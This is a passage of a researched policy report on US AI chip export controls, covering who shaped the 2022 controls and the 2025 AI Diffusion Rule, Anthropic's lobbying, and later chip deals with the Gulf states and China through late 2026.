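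Sacks said that people who feared AI were only pretending to be China hawks, but Davis thought they really were hawks because they feared what would happen if authoritarian governments got advanced AI. He blamed them for pushing Washington towards a cold war. On their motives, the reported histories are closer to Davis's view. The former officials WIRED interviewed talked about China reaching a threshold first, much as he had described.

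Davis pointed to real connections. Matheny had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, a centre of longtermist research, and had warned publicly about the danger of human extinction. Flynn came from the institute's AI governance group and later ran for Congress with support from other longtermists. Khan published with the same circle. In March 2021 he, Fischer, Leung and others published *AI Policy Levers*, an Oxford study of the tools Washington could use to shape AI development. *AI Policy Levers* thanked both Matheny and Flynn for their comments.

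Davis was less careful about what these people had recommended. He treated Flynn's 2020 brief as a call for tighter semiconductor controls, but the brief supported tighter controls only on chipmaking machines and argued against restricting chips. He also counted Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the NSCAI, as a key longtermist. Commenters disputed this on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the article was shared under the title *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*. One replied that plenty of people had talked about existential risk from AI and that "it doesn't mean they're all longtermists". If Schmidt was not a longtermist, the commission's support for the controls is evidence that the idea had spread beyond the movement.

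The person who posted the article saw a conflict between two aims of effective altruists: making AI safe and preventing a war between great powers. Some effective altruists oppose the controls for that reason, so longtermism alone cannot explain why Matheny and his colleagues favoured them.

### Originated, designed or hastened?

The people Open Philanthropy funded did not originate the effort to keep China behind in chips. Trump's Commerce Department was already targeting Huawei and SMIC, and regulators had been limiting China's access to chipmaking equipment for years. Others were also arguing for stricter equipment controls in 2020. *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (Layton, 2020) reviewed the policy for China Tech Threat, an advocacy project far removed from effective altruism. CSET may have a better claim to one part of the strategy, using chipmaking equipment to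 control who gets advanced AI. Matheny was recommending that in January 2019, ten months before the commission's interim report.

CSET alumni did design much of the October 2022 rule. Both magazines describe them as central to the work, and the equipment controls resemble the proposals in their papers. The rule was a bigger change than anything the Trump administration had tried. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* called its aims an "unprecedented departure" from the principles of an integrated world economy.

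Without the people around CSET, stricter controls on equipment would probably still have come, perhaps a year or two later and in a weaker form. Any administration in 2021 would have faced a hawkish Congress and a Pentagon worried about Chinese supercomputers, and would have had a legal tool that had just worked against Huawei. A ban on selling AI chips to all of China, in the same month and without the allies, seems much less likely. The ban took staff who already understood the supply chain, thought computing power would decide the future of AI, and could persuade a president before Nvidia shipped the H100. So the people around CSET probably brought about the chip ban, although they had argued against one in print.

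It is harder to judge how much of their thinking was about AI safety, but Khan left one clear example. In a box in his January 2021 paper, under the heading "An AI Governance Proposal", he suggested that governments first require reports on exports of AI chips to countries of concern. They could then restrict anyone they found to be "developing or deploying AI unsafely or unethically", in case such developers set off a race in which everybody neglected safety. Military uses would be another ground for restriction. This is the kind of compute governance Sacks had in mind, but BIS did not adopt it. Officials in 2022 looked at where a chip was going and how powerful it was, regardless of how much care a Chinese laboratory took over safety.

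## Who shaped the Diffusion Rule, and how much AI safety thinking is in it?

In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looked beyond a chip's power and destination to how a foreign operator guarded its server rooms, who rented its computing power, and how much computation a developer had used to train a model. Compute governance researchers had already written about these things. Of all the chip controls, this one is the most likely to include ideas from AI safety.

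### Ben Buchanan's part

Albergotti (2025), in the Semafor report *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, called Ben Buchanan, a former CSET scholar who became President Biden's special adviser on AI, "one of the key architects of the AI diffusion rule". Albergotti gave no source and did not say which parts Buchanan had designed. The Washington Examiner later quoted the phrase while discussing the restrictions on China, as if it referred to Biden's chip controls in general. Buchanan was involved in the 2022 controls, but Semafor was writing about the 2025 rule.

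Buchanan worked at the White House, first on the National Security Council and then in the chief of staff's office. Less is publicly known about the people at Commerce who turned the policy into regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed four employees who could answer questions about the rule, but they did not necessarily write it. The rule also expanded a validated status for foreign data centres that BIS had created in October 2024.

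Other parts of the rule seem to have come from diplomacy. In CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a podcast recorded on the day the rule came out, Gregory Allen said the rule extended the logic of the agreement over Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 to the whole world. Emirati diplomats had told him they were willing to cut their AI ties with China because American technology was better, and he thought the rule made the same offer to other countries.

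Buchanan described his aims in a public interview with Allen on 9 December 2024, five weeks before the rule's publication (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). Asked what should decide which countries got American chips, he said that officials wanted "above all" to stop chips from reaching China. They also wanted to know where the chips were going and who was using them, and would "probably have some thoughts on the number of chips". He accepted that American companies would want some data centres abroad, but he also wanted companies to be able to build at home, because the country had regretted letting chip manufacturing move overseas. The worldwide licences, the caps and the rule that American cloud firms keep half their computing power at home all fit these aims.

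He also talked about safety, but not as a reason for restricting chips. He said "You can go faster when you go safer," which suggests he did not want to slow AI down. His examples were the AI Safety Institute, where companies could volunteer their models for testing, and the early railways, whose trains went faster once companies and the government had agreed on safety standards.

Buchanan was speaking six weeks before Republicans took over, and he said he hoped for continuity, so he had a reason to dwell on China. Allen also pointed out that an agency has to publish the reasons that give it legal authority to act, but not every reason its officials had in mind. He asked whether the most advanced AI models had been on Buchanan's mind in 2022. Buchanan said he had been convinced of the importance of computing power since before he joined the government, and pointed to an article he had written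 as a professor. He would not speak for his colleagues. He said China's military use of American chips was beyond dispute, and "that's kind of all you need".

So he did believe strongly that computing power would decide which country led in AI, a view the official justification for the 2022 rule had left out. People who fear losing control of AI often share that belief, but so do people who simply want America to win.

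Allen thought the Diffusion Rule had a more urgent motive. He compared it to a tool kept behind glass, and said the administration had broken the glass "in case of emergency" because officials thought a transformative moment was only a handful of years away. He cited the striking test results OpenAI announced for its o3 model in December 2024. Those results can't explain the rule's design, since the White House said it had been consulting on it for ten months, but they may have made officials more determined to publish before they left office. Even on Allen's account, the emergency was that China might reach the transformative moment first.

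Critics accuse Buchanan of a conflict of interest because Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind his old research centre, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had answered only to the White House and had always wanted American rather than Chinese leadership in AI, with safe technology. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that a donor gave him orders, but it doesn't address his later work for Anthropic. Moskovitz still owned his stake in the company while officials were writing the rule. In 2025 he moved the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

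### What outside groups published, and when

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2024 by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, has a better claim to have influenced the rule than a think tank's praise in April 2025, after the rule was issued. The paper made the general case for governing AI through chips. It argued that regulators can detect large clusters of chips, count them and deny them to particular users, and that only a few companies make them. A government could therefore use chips to see who was developing powerful AI, influence who got the resources, and enforce rules. The paper also warned that badly designed controls could damage privacy and concentrate power.

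*Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in May 2024, graded defences by the attackers they could stop, up to the best-resourced state spies. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was running RAND by then.

These two works contain ideas that turn up in the rule, but neither proposes national chip quotas. There was also little public campaigning for quotas. In September 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, posted a commentary that was doubtful about controls on physical goods and said companies like Nvidia had redesigned their products to get round the law (CNAS, 2024). Three months later the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that the question of how widely to share American AI had received "surprisingly limited public attention".

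Companies knew more than the public because the White House consulted them. Allen reported that they complained about being given ten days to comment on a very complicated policy. Both accounts could be true if officials discussed their aims for months and shared the details only at the end.

Heim had moved to RAND by the time the rule appeared. His paper explaining it came out on 14 January 2025, one day after it took effect, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*. Publishing a detailed paper that quickly suggests he knew the rule's outline in advance, though the press had been covering industry's objections for a month. He described compute as a strategic leverage point that Washington was using to shape how AI spread around the world. Three days later he discussed the rule on a podcast with Janet Egan of CNAS (CNAS, *Lawfare Daily*, 2025).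 Both had co-written the 2024 paper on computing power. They were therefore early advocates of compute governance and early interpreters of the rule, but this doesn't show that they drafted it.

CNAS filed its formal comment, *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), on 29 April, two weeks before Commerce announced the rescission. CNAS endorsed the rule's security aims but noted that its complexity had worried foreign partners. It wanted to keep something like the caps for countries that could "leapfrog the U.S. lead", naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and to keep small orders easy for everyone else. By July, in a report on global computing power, CNAS (2025) was presenting "AI diplomacy with compute leadership" as the way forward and "compute containment" as the restrictive alternative.

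The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of the Oxford group where Carrick Flynn had worked before CSET, is much closer to the AI safety movement than CNAS is. Yet *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, which GovAI wrote after the rule came out, argued that promoting American AI abroad could help protect the country at home. This is close to what David Sacks wanted, although GovAI wanted the promotion alongside controls.

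Open Philanthropy's published grants include money for RAND, CNAS and the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on innovation policy. RAND funded its paper *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* with operating income and philanthropic gifts. The paper rejects the idea that the United States and China are sprinting towards artificial general intelligence, and recommends preparing for a marathon to spread the use of AI. So having donors in common did not lead these think tanks to the same view of how AI would develop.

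The clearest case of a donor paying for chip-control advocacy came after the rule. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $240,597 to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, to "develop and build support for proposals" on enforcing the controls. Good Ventures' *Institute for Security and Technology — AI Chip Export Control Initiative* (2025) lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025), which IST published two weeks after the rescission, instead gives the project's purpose as keeping processors away from malicious actors who threatened national security. Sacks could reasonably cite the grant as evidence that a foundation worried about AI risk supports chip controls for that reason. But the grant was for work on enforcement in 2025, so it can't show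 who designed the caps in 2024.

### The provisions compared

The table compares the rule's main provisions with earlier compute governance proposals, mostly from Sastry and colleagues, Saif Khan's 2021 paper for CSET, and RAND's work on model weights.

| Provision of the Diffusion Rule | Counterpart in earlier proposals | Reason that requires no fear of runaway AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide licences and country caps | Partial: influence who gets large amounts of compute | Stop smuggling to China through other countries |
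| Limits on where US cloud firms could build | No close counterpart | Keep the largest data centres in the United States |
| Control on closed model weights above 10^26 operations | Close: use training compute to decide which models need oversight | Stop hostile states copying the best models |
| Security standards for data centres | Close: protect weights from theft | Stop Chinese espionage |
| Chip counts and proof of location | Close: keep a register of advanced chips | Find out when chips go missing |
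| Limits on renting compute to outsiders for frontier training | Close: check large cloud customers | Stop Chinese firms training models abroad |
| Removal of advanced Chinese chips | No close counterpart | Hold back Huawei |
| Exemption for small orders | Close: leave small users alone | Spare universities and BIS the paperwork |

The control on model weights is the part of the rule that most plausibly came from thinking about AI risk. Matheny had warned Commerce in 2019 that AI software was hard to define, but by 2025 BIS had accepted a definition based on training compute. It used the same threshold as Biden's 2023 executive order, which told developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS's main examples of the danger were biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, which AI safety researchers often discuss as misuse.

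Even here, BIS designed a control that fits competition between countries better than fear of dangerous models. It exempted open-weight models, and its threshold for closed ones would have risen as open ones improved. That makes sense if the purpose is to avoid restricting what adversaries can already download, but much less sense if models above a certain ability are dangerous whoever has them, because the restriction would have relaxed just as such models became freely available. CNAS supported the control for a different reason. It thought the weight protections would stop adversaries from training the best models on rented computers, and it suggested identity checks on very large cloud customers if the administration dropped those protections.

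The security standards also have two origins. An AI developer who fears that criminals will steal a dangerous model wants guards, alarms and staff checks, and so does an intelligence agency that expects Chinese spies. The standards would look much the same for either purpose, so nobody can infer the drafters' fears from them.

AI safety thinking had the least influence on the caps and the limits on cloud firms, which caused most of the anger abroad. Harithas noted that Washington had gone from deciding who could import chips to deciding where companies could put them and how they had to protect them. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI might like having fewer places to train a frontier model, but the rule put no limit on what American firms could build in the United States and encouraged them to build more there. That fits the goal of keeping American companies ahead much better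 than it addresses a fear of losing control.

### What safety advocates did not get

In the Diffusion Rule, as in 2022, BIS left out Khan's 2021 idea of restricting developers for unsafe work. A validated operator had to protect its chips and show that they had not been moved, but it did not have to test its models for dangerous behaviour or show that it could shut them down. A company that was careless about AI safety could therefore have qualified if it secured its chips and had no Chinese ties.

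Sastry and colleagues had considered more intrusive measures, such as having manufacturers limit how many chips could work together or build chips that required several parties to approve a risky training run. They also discussed using chips to change the overall pace of AI progress. They presented these as options to study, with warnings, and BIS adopted none of them. It did ask some operators to prove where their chips were, a modest version of the same idea.

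*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay in the Institute for Progress's collection of AI projects, describes what a fuller version might look like. Developers could use features built into chips to prove claims about their work, such as that a model had passed certain safety tests, without revealing anything confidential. The essay names deliberate misuse and loss of control as risks of wide access. It also argues that verification could spread AI faster, because buyers who could prove what they were doing would not need such tight restrictions. The Warsaw cloud company, with its order for 60,000 chips, might have preferred verification to a national cap.

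The requirement that American developers report large training runs to the government was in Biden's executive order, not in the Diffusion Rule. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, months before Commerce gave up the rule, and keeping the rule would not have restored the requirement.

### Anthropic's case for the rule

Anthropic supported stronger chip controls in its March 2025 policy recommendations but did not mention the Diffusion Rule, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. On 29 April, the same day as CNAS, the company filed its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which "strongly supports" the rule and urges the administration to keep the compliance date of 15 May.

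Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary of its full comment, lists three changes. Middle-group countries with secure data centres should be able to obtain more chips through agreements with Washington. BIS should lower the limit under which orders needed no licence, 1,700 H100-class chips or about $40 million worth, because smugglers could place several orders just below it. And Congress should give BIS more money for enforcement. The full comment adds that countries with a high risk of smuggling should have to sign an agreement before hosting more than 50,000 chips. They would have to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop their companies working with the Chinese military.

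Anthropic's argument was almost entirely about China. It expected "powerful AI", which it compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and thought the first country to have it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It said Chinese developers were short of computing power and would get it through shell companies unless licences were required worldwide. Anthropic also discussed help with biological weapons and cyber attacks. It did not argue that AI systems might escape human control, although the company was founded out of concern about AI safety.

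Sacks's charge of rebranding fits this document better than it fits the CSET papers. Anthropic was writing to a Republican administration, praised the first Trump administration several times, and left out the risk it is best known for warning about. Companies lobby with arguments that the government is likely to accept, so the omission is weak evidence of what Anthropic believed. Albergotti quoted a fuller version of the reasoning, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave in May 2025. Clark said that if AI became as powerful as its developers expected, data centres around the world would turn into "factories that can turn out both cars and tanks", and Washington would have to look closely at who controlled them.

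Much of Anthropic's comment supports the older controls on China more than the Diffusion Rule. It reasoned that Chinese developers would fall further behind as chips improved, but this would also have happened without caps on Poland or India. The arguments specific to the rule were about smuggling, stockpiling and data centres moving abroad.

Some of the smuggling evidence is poor. Anthropic described an operation that sent 53,000 banned chips, worth $12 million, to China. That is about $226 a chip, and Anthropic's own figures put an H100 at over $23,000, so these can hardly have been advanced AI processors. The smuggler who hid processors in a false pregnancy bump was carrying Intel Alder Lake chips, made for ordinary personal computers. A Singaporean fraud case, in which prosecutors spoke of $390 million of servers, is much better evidence, though it was still an allegation at that point.

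Anthropic also openly stated facts that suggest a commercial motive. It wrote that American developers did not have enough chips, and that there were not enough chips and power equipment to build data centres quickly both at home and abroad. The caps would have sent more of this scarce supply to the United States, where Anthropic does most of its buying. A Polish competitor could point out that Anthropic would have gained from the rule even if no chip had ever reached China, though that does not make the security argument wrong.

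### The three officials

By 30 May 2025 Anthropic had hired Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, and Buchanan was advising it on safety and other matters, according to Albergotti. White House officials had complained about the hires at a recent meeting. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that Buchanan had also opposed the administration's Gulf chip deals. Sacks later wrote on social media that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over" (quoted by MRC Free Speech America, 2026).

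One explanation for the hires is that these officials already agreed with the company. In 2020, before Anthropic existed, Chhabra and Buchanan both wrote about keeping China from controlling advanced chips or computing power. Chhabra has held this hawkish position under three administrations. In Senate testimony for Anthropic in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) said the Chinese Communist Party wanted "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies.

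The rule's content gives little support to a more damaging explanation, that officials wrote it to please a company they hoped to join. The rule would have put conditions on where Anthropic could store its most advanced models, while exempting developers who publish their weights. It would also have limited the foreign expansion of the cloud firms that supply Anthropic's computing power. And BIS included an exemption for small orders that Anthropic thought was too generous.

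None of this rules out an informal understanding. Job discussions before January 2025 would be evidence of one, as would proof that Anthropic had seen drafts its competitors had not. The dates of the hires are not evidence of one, because an official who sincerely believed in the rule would have been free to join the company in the same months as one who was hoping for a job.

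## Which chip sales followed, in the Gulf and to China?

The Trump administration's first alternative to the Diffusion Rule was the set of Gulf chip deals that Ben Buchanan reportedly opposed. It announced them in May 2025, the same week it rescinded the rule. Rescinding the rule was not enough to allow the sales, because BIS had required licences for Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) since October 2023, as it had for some forty countries besides China. That requirement stayed in force, so every large sale to the Gulf, like every sale to China, still needed US government approval.

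### The agreements of May 2025

The UAE agreement centred on a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned power supply of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, Microsoft's Emirati partner, would build it, and American companies would run much of it. According to press reports, up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year were under discussion, a fifth of them for G42. In Saudi Arabia the main buyer was Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched that week. Nvidia announced that Humain would start with 18,000 chips from its Blackwell generation, the successor to Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

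The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to US rules, including its protections against diversion. It also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

Neither agreement was a licence, and the first large approvals came only in November 2025. The US authorised the UAE and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 chips each, according to Hindustan Times' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). It had previously barred major GPU exports to the Gulf for fear that the chips would reach China. The buyers, G42 and Humain, had to accept security and reporting requirements.

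These first licences covered far fewer chips than the 500,000 a year that had been discussed, but they exceeded the Diffusion Rule's country caps. The Blackwell chips, Nvidia's GB300s, each have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 60,000, nearly four times that of an H100, so 35,000 of them total about 2.1 billion TPP. The rule would have allowed the UAE 790 million over three years, or 1.58 billion if its government gave security assurances. G42 could have got most of the chips under the rule by becoming a validated end user, a status with a separate ceiling of 1.58 billion TPP at the end of 2025.

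### Licence-free access for the UAE

In July 2026 BIS went much further, letting G42 and its cloud division, Core42, buy the most advanced American AI chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). It gave eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon and xAI, the same permission for their projects in the UAE. It also promised to "favorably review" applications from MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund. Other buyers in the country still need licences.

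The same rule removed the UAE from BIS's lists of countries of concern for chemical weapons and missiles, and put it in the group of Washington's closest export control partners. BIS cited Emirati cooperation in the US war with Iran, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the wider access as a reward. Military help has little to do with whether G42 can keep chips away from Chinese companies, though it may be some evidence of how far Washington can trust the Emirati government.

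Under a 17-word clause in the roughly 5,000-word rule, G42 and Core42 will lose their status in April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS renews its approval. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such language and could not tell whether G42 would need to incorporate in an American state or sell a majority stake to an American owner. G42 said only that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with the requirements. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring.

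In May 2025, Carnegie's analysts doubted that this kind of bilateral bargaining could work on a large scale. After two earlier rounds of negotiation, two companies got a custom arrangement that lasts nine months, and nobody outside BIS can say what its main condition means.

The campus is still at an early stage. Its first big cluster is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in late October that G42 expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026. At roughly two kilowatts a chip, including cooling and networking, that could power about 100,000 Blackwell chips, nearly three times the number approved for the UAE in 2025. *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026) reported that Nvidia's Ruth Berry said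 in October that the company's plans for the region had not changed despite the war. There is no public count of the chips that have arrived in the Gulf like the one Congress has released for China.

### Qatar and Israel

The largest Gulf approval, on 23 November 2026, covered 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar. Up to 200,000 will go to data centres in Qatar that American companies own, and the rest to QAI, Qatar's state-owned AI company. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values the chips at tens of billions of dollars. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI.

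The split resembles the Diffusion Rule's preference for American operators. If QAI's 100,000 chips are GB300s, they total about 6 billion TPP, somewhat more than the 5.06 billion the rule would have allowed a validated company in one country by 2027. The rule would also have capped the American operators' share at 7 per cent of each company's worldwide computing power, but a few of the largest cloud companies could probably have shared 200,000 chips within that limit.

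A week later Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 Blackwell and Rubin chips in Israel by 2030 (Rubin is the generation after Blackwell). This is a four-year commercial plan, not a licence like the Qatari approval, so the two should not be added together.

### Do the deals spread American technology?

David Sacks had defended the Gulf partnerships by arguing that refusing to sell those countries chips pushed them towards China, and that the country with the biggest "ecosystem" would win the AI race. The UAE's projects so far fit his prediction well. EnterpriseAM found that almost all of the country's access to advanced chips traces back to Nvidia, and that much of the software comes from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle. The Gulf investor MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Sacks had earlier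 placed Anthropic in a network hostile to the Gulf deals.

It is harder to show that the UAE would otherwise have chosen Chinese chips. Emirati diplomats had told Gregory Allen of CSIS that they were ready to cut AI ties with China. If they were, Washington had the leverage to ask for strict conditions. The partnership may also be less lasting than Sacks hopes. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who thinks the Gulf gains autonomy by building into America's computing network, told EnterpriseAM that the region was "steadily inching toward AI sovereignty". G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants to sell AI services abroad, which could make his company a distributor of American technology or a competitor to American cloud firms.

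Critics worried first about diversion to China. Smuggling is probably the lesser danger at a large campus with a few known operators, which is easier to inspect than many small buyers. A Chinese company could gain as much by renting the chips in place. The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers such rentals, in the Gulf and everywhere else. According to The National Law Review, BIS adds up the computing power that linked data centres provide to Chinese companies, including access through intermediaries. But enforcement depends heavily on what an operator knows about its customers and is willing to record. When BIS let Nvidia ship to G42 without an application, it gave up the chance to ask about those customers before each large order. Its main remaining leverage is the April 2027 deadline.

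The other worry was that the largest data centres would leave the United States. To address this, the UAE promised to match data centres built there with ones in the United States, and it has begun to do so. Core42 is expanding a site at Lake Mariner, New York, from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. Together these come to 80 megawatts, compared with 200 for the first phase of Stargate UAE alone. This comparison understates the Emirati contribution because it excludes whatever MGX's investments in American AI companies have paid for, which is harder to check.

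War has since made the location of data centres matter more. Washington has used American ownership as a safeguard against China in the Gulf, but ownership does not protect data centres from missiles. In March 2026 strikes hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE and damaged two of the company's data-centre zones. In September the company said it could not restore access to data that customers had kept only in one of those zones.

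### The H20: stopped, released, then unwanted

The administration first tightened controls on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it imposed a licence requirement on the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China. Nvidia warned investors that this could lead to charges of up to $5.5 billion, and it took a charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter that ended that month. In July, officials assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* described the reversal as quiet. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China.

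By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20 and pressing them to choose domestic chips. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025. The US government's 15 per cent share would be about $7.5 million.

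### Charging for a licence

The 15 per cent payment drew two legal objections. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that gives BIS its powers, forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence application.

One reply to the constitutional objection is that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay, so the payment was arguably not a tax. This reply is weak, because the companies could not sell without the licences and had to pay to get them. A stronger reply is that a chip sent straight from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese customer does not leave any American state. But this does not help with the statute, whose ban on fees applies wherever the chip ships from. In August 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment. A court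 was unlikely to settle the matter soon, because the two companies with the clearest grounds to sue were also the two that wanted the licences.

Trump cleared the H200 for China in December 2025 in return for a 25 per cent cut, which the administration collects through an import tariff instead of a fee for the export licence. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they have to pass through the United States for testing, and the government charges the 25 per cent tariff when they arrive. An import tariff is much easier to defend in court than a licence fee, but a challenger could still argue that a duty aimed at chips on their way to China is effectively an export tax. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not collect a harbour charge on exports, because the charge was a tax and not a fee for services.

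There is also a policy objection. A payment to the Treasury doesn't make a chip less dangerous if the chip would strengthen the Chinese military, and if it wouldn't, there is little security reason to require the licence. The best reply is that the licence conditions are supposed to manage the risk, and that the tariff has nothing to do with security.

### The H200 rule

The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. It has the H100's computing hardware with more memory, so its TPP is about 15,800. That is more than three times the limit above which BIS had presumed denial of export licenses since 2022, and more than six times the 2,400 limit that the H20 fits under.

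On 15 January 2026, BIS published the rule that carried out Trump's decision. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) listed the conditions. An exporter must not use up production capacity that American customers need. It may send China and Macau no more than half the quantity it ships to customers in the United States. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures that include screening. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that sales under these conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

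The volume cap protects American buyers more than it limits China, because it is based on US sales rather than on how much computing power China can safely have. By the end of May 2026, BIS had approved about 879,000 chips for Chinese companies. To ship them all, Nvidia and AMD together would have had to sell about 1.76 million comparable chips in the United States.

### What Washington approved and what Beijing let in

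Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the approval figures public on 19 November 2026, using a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release licence records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approvals, which covered the six months from December 2025, included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

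The Pentagon lists all four of those companies as linked to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the Biden controls, called it "astonishing" that they accounted for over 30 per cent of the chips, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The criticism may be partly unfair to the officials who handled the applications, because the Pentagon added three of the four to its list only after BIS had approved their chips, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), a German-language digest of news reports. But BIS had justified the original controls by arguing that civilian and military users in China are hard to tell apart, which applies whether or not a company is listed.

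The committee also alleged that Nvidia had proposed to use possible smuggling fronts in some of its sales. Nvidia replied to the release that its licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

For months, almost no company with approval to sell chips to China shipped any. The released records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received one. In July Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also described deliveries as negligible that month, even though more buyers had licences. Nvidia's August sales forecast to investors assumed no data-centre revenue from China.

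Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Beijing was the main obstacle to larger deliveries. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, cited two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Officials, who wanted to reduce dependence on American technology, had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited quantities for training models, probably fewer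 than 200,000 chips in total, but should prefer Chinese processors for running the models.

The estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At about $23,500 a chip, the price implied by Anthropic's figures for the H100, the stockpile would cost about $14 billion, but the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts would buy only about 100,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the estimate is too high. In either case, the chips had already gone where the licence was supposed to control them, because American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China.

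Chinese companies wanted more chips than their government allowed. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export limits. At list price, those orders came to over $35 billion, nearly fifteen times Nvidia's quarterly sales of licensed chips. Nvidia's largest reported business with China was therefore in chips that the controls did not restrict.

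### The deals side by side

| Date | Buyer | Chip | Condition | Approved | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Chinese companies | Nvidia H20, AMD MI308 | 15% of revenue to the US government | Number not public | About $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025 |
| November 2025 | G42 (UAE) | Nvidia Blackwell | Security and reporting requirements | Up to 35,000 | No public count |
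| November 2025 | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Nvidia Blackwell | Security and reporting requirements | Up to 35,000 | No public count |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Chinese companies | Nvidia H200, AMD MI325X | 25% tariff, US testing, buyer checks, volume cap | About 879,000 of 3.4 million requested | None by May 2026; $2.4 billion of Hopper products from late July to October |
| July 2026 | G42 and Core42 (UAE) | Most advanced AI chips | Become American companies or win renewal by 6 April 2027 | Licence-free | No public count |
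| July 2026 | Eight American companies in the UAE | Most advanced AI chips | For their UAE projects | Licence-free | No public count |
| November 2026 | American data-centre owners and QAI (Qatar) | Advanced chips, model not given | Up to 200,000 for American-owned sites | 300,000 | No public count |

### Case-by-case approval in place of a ban

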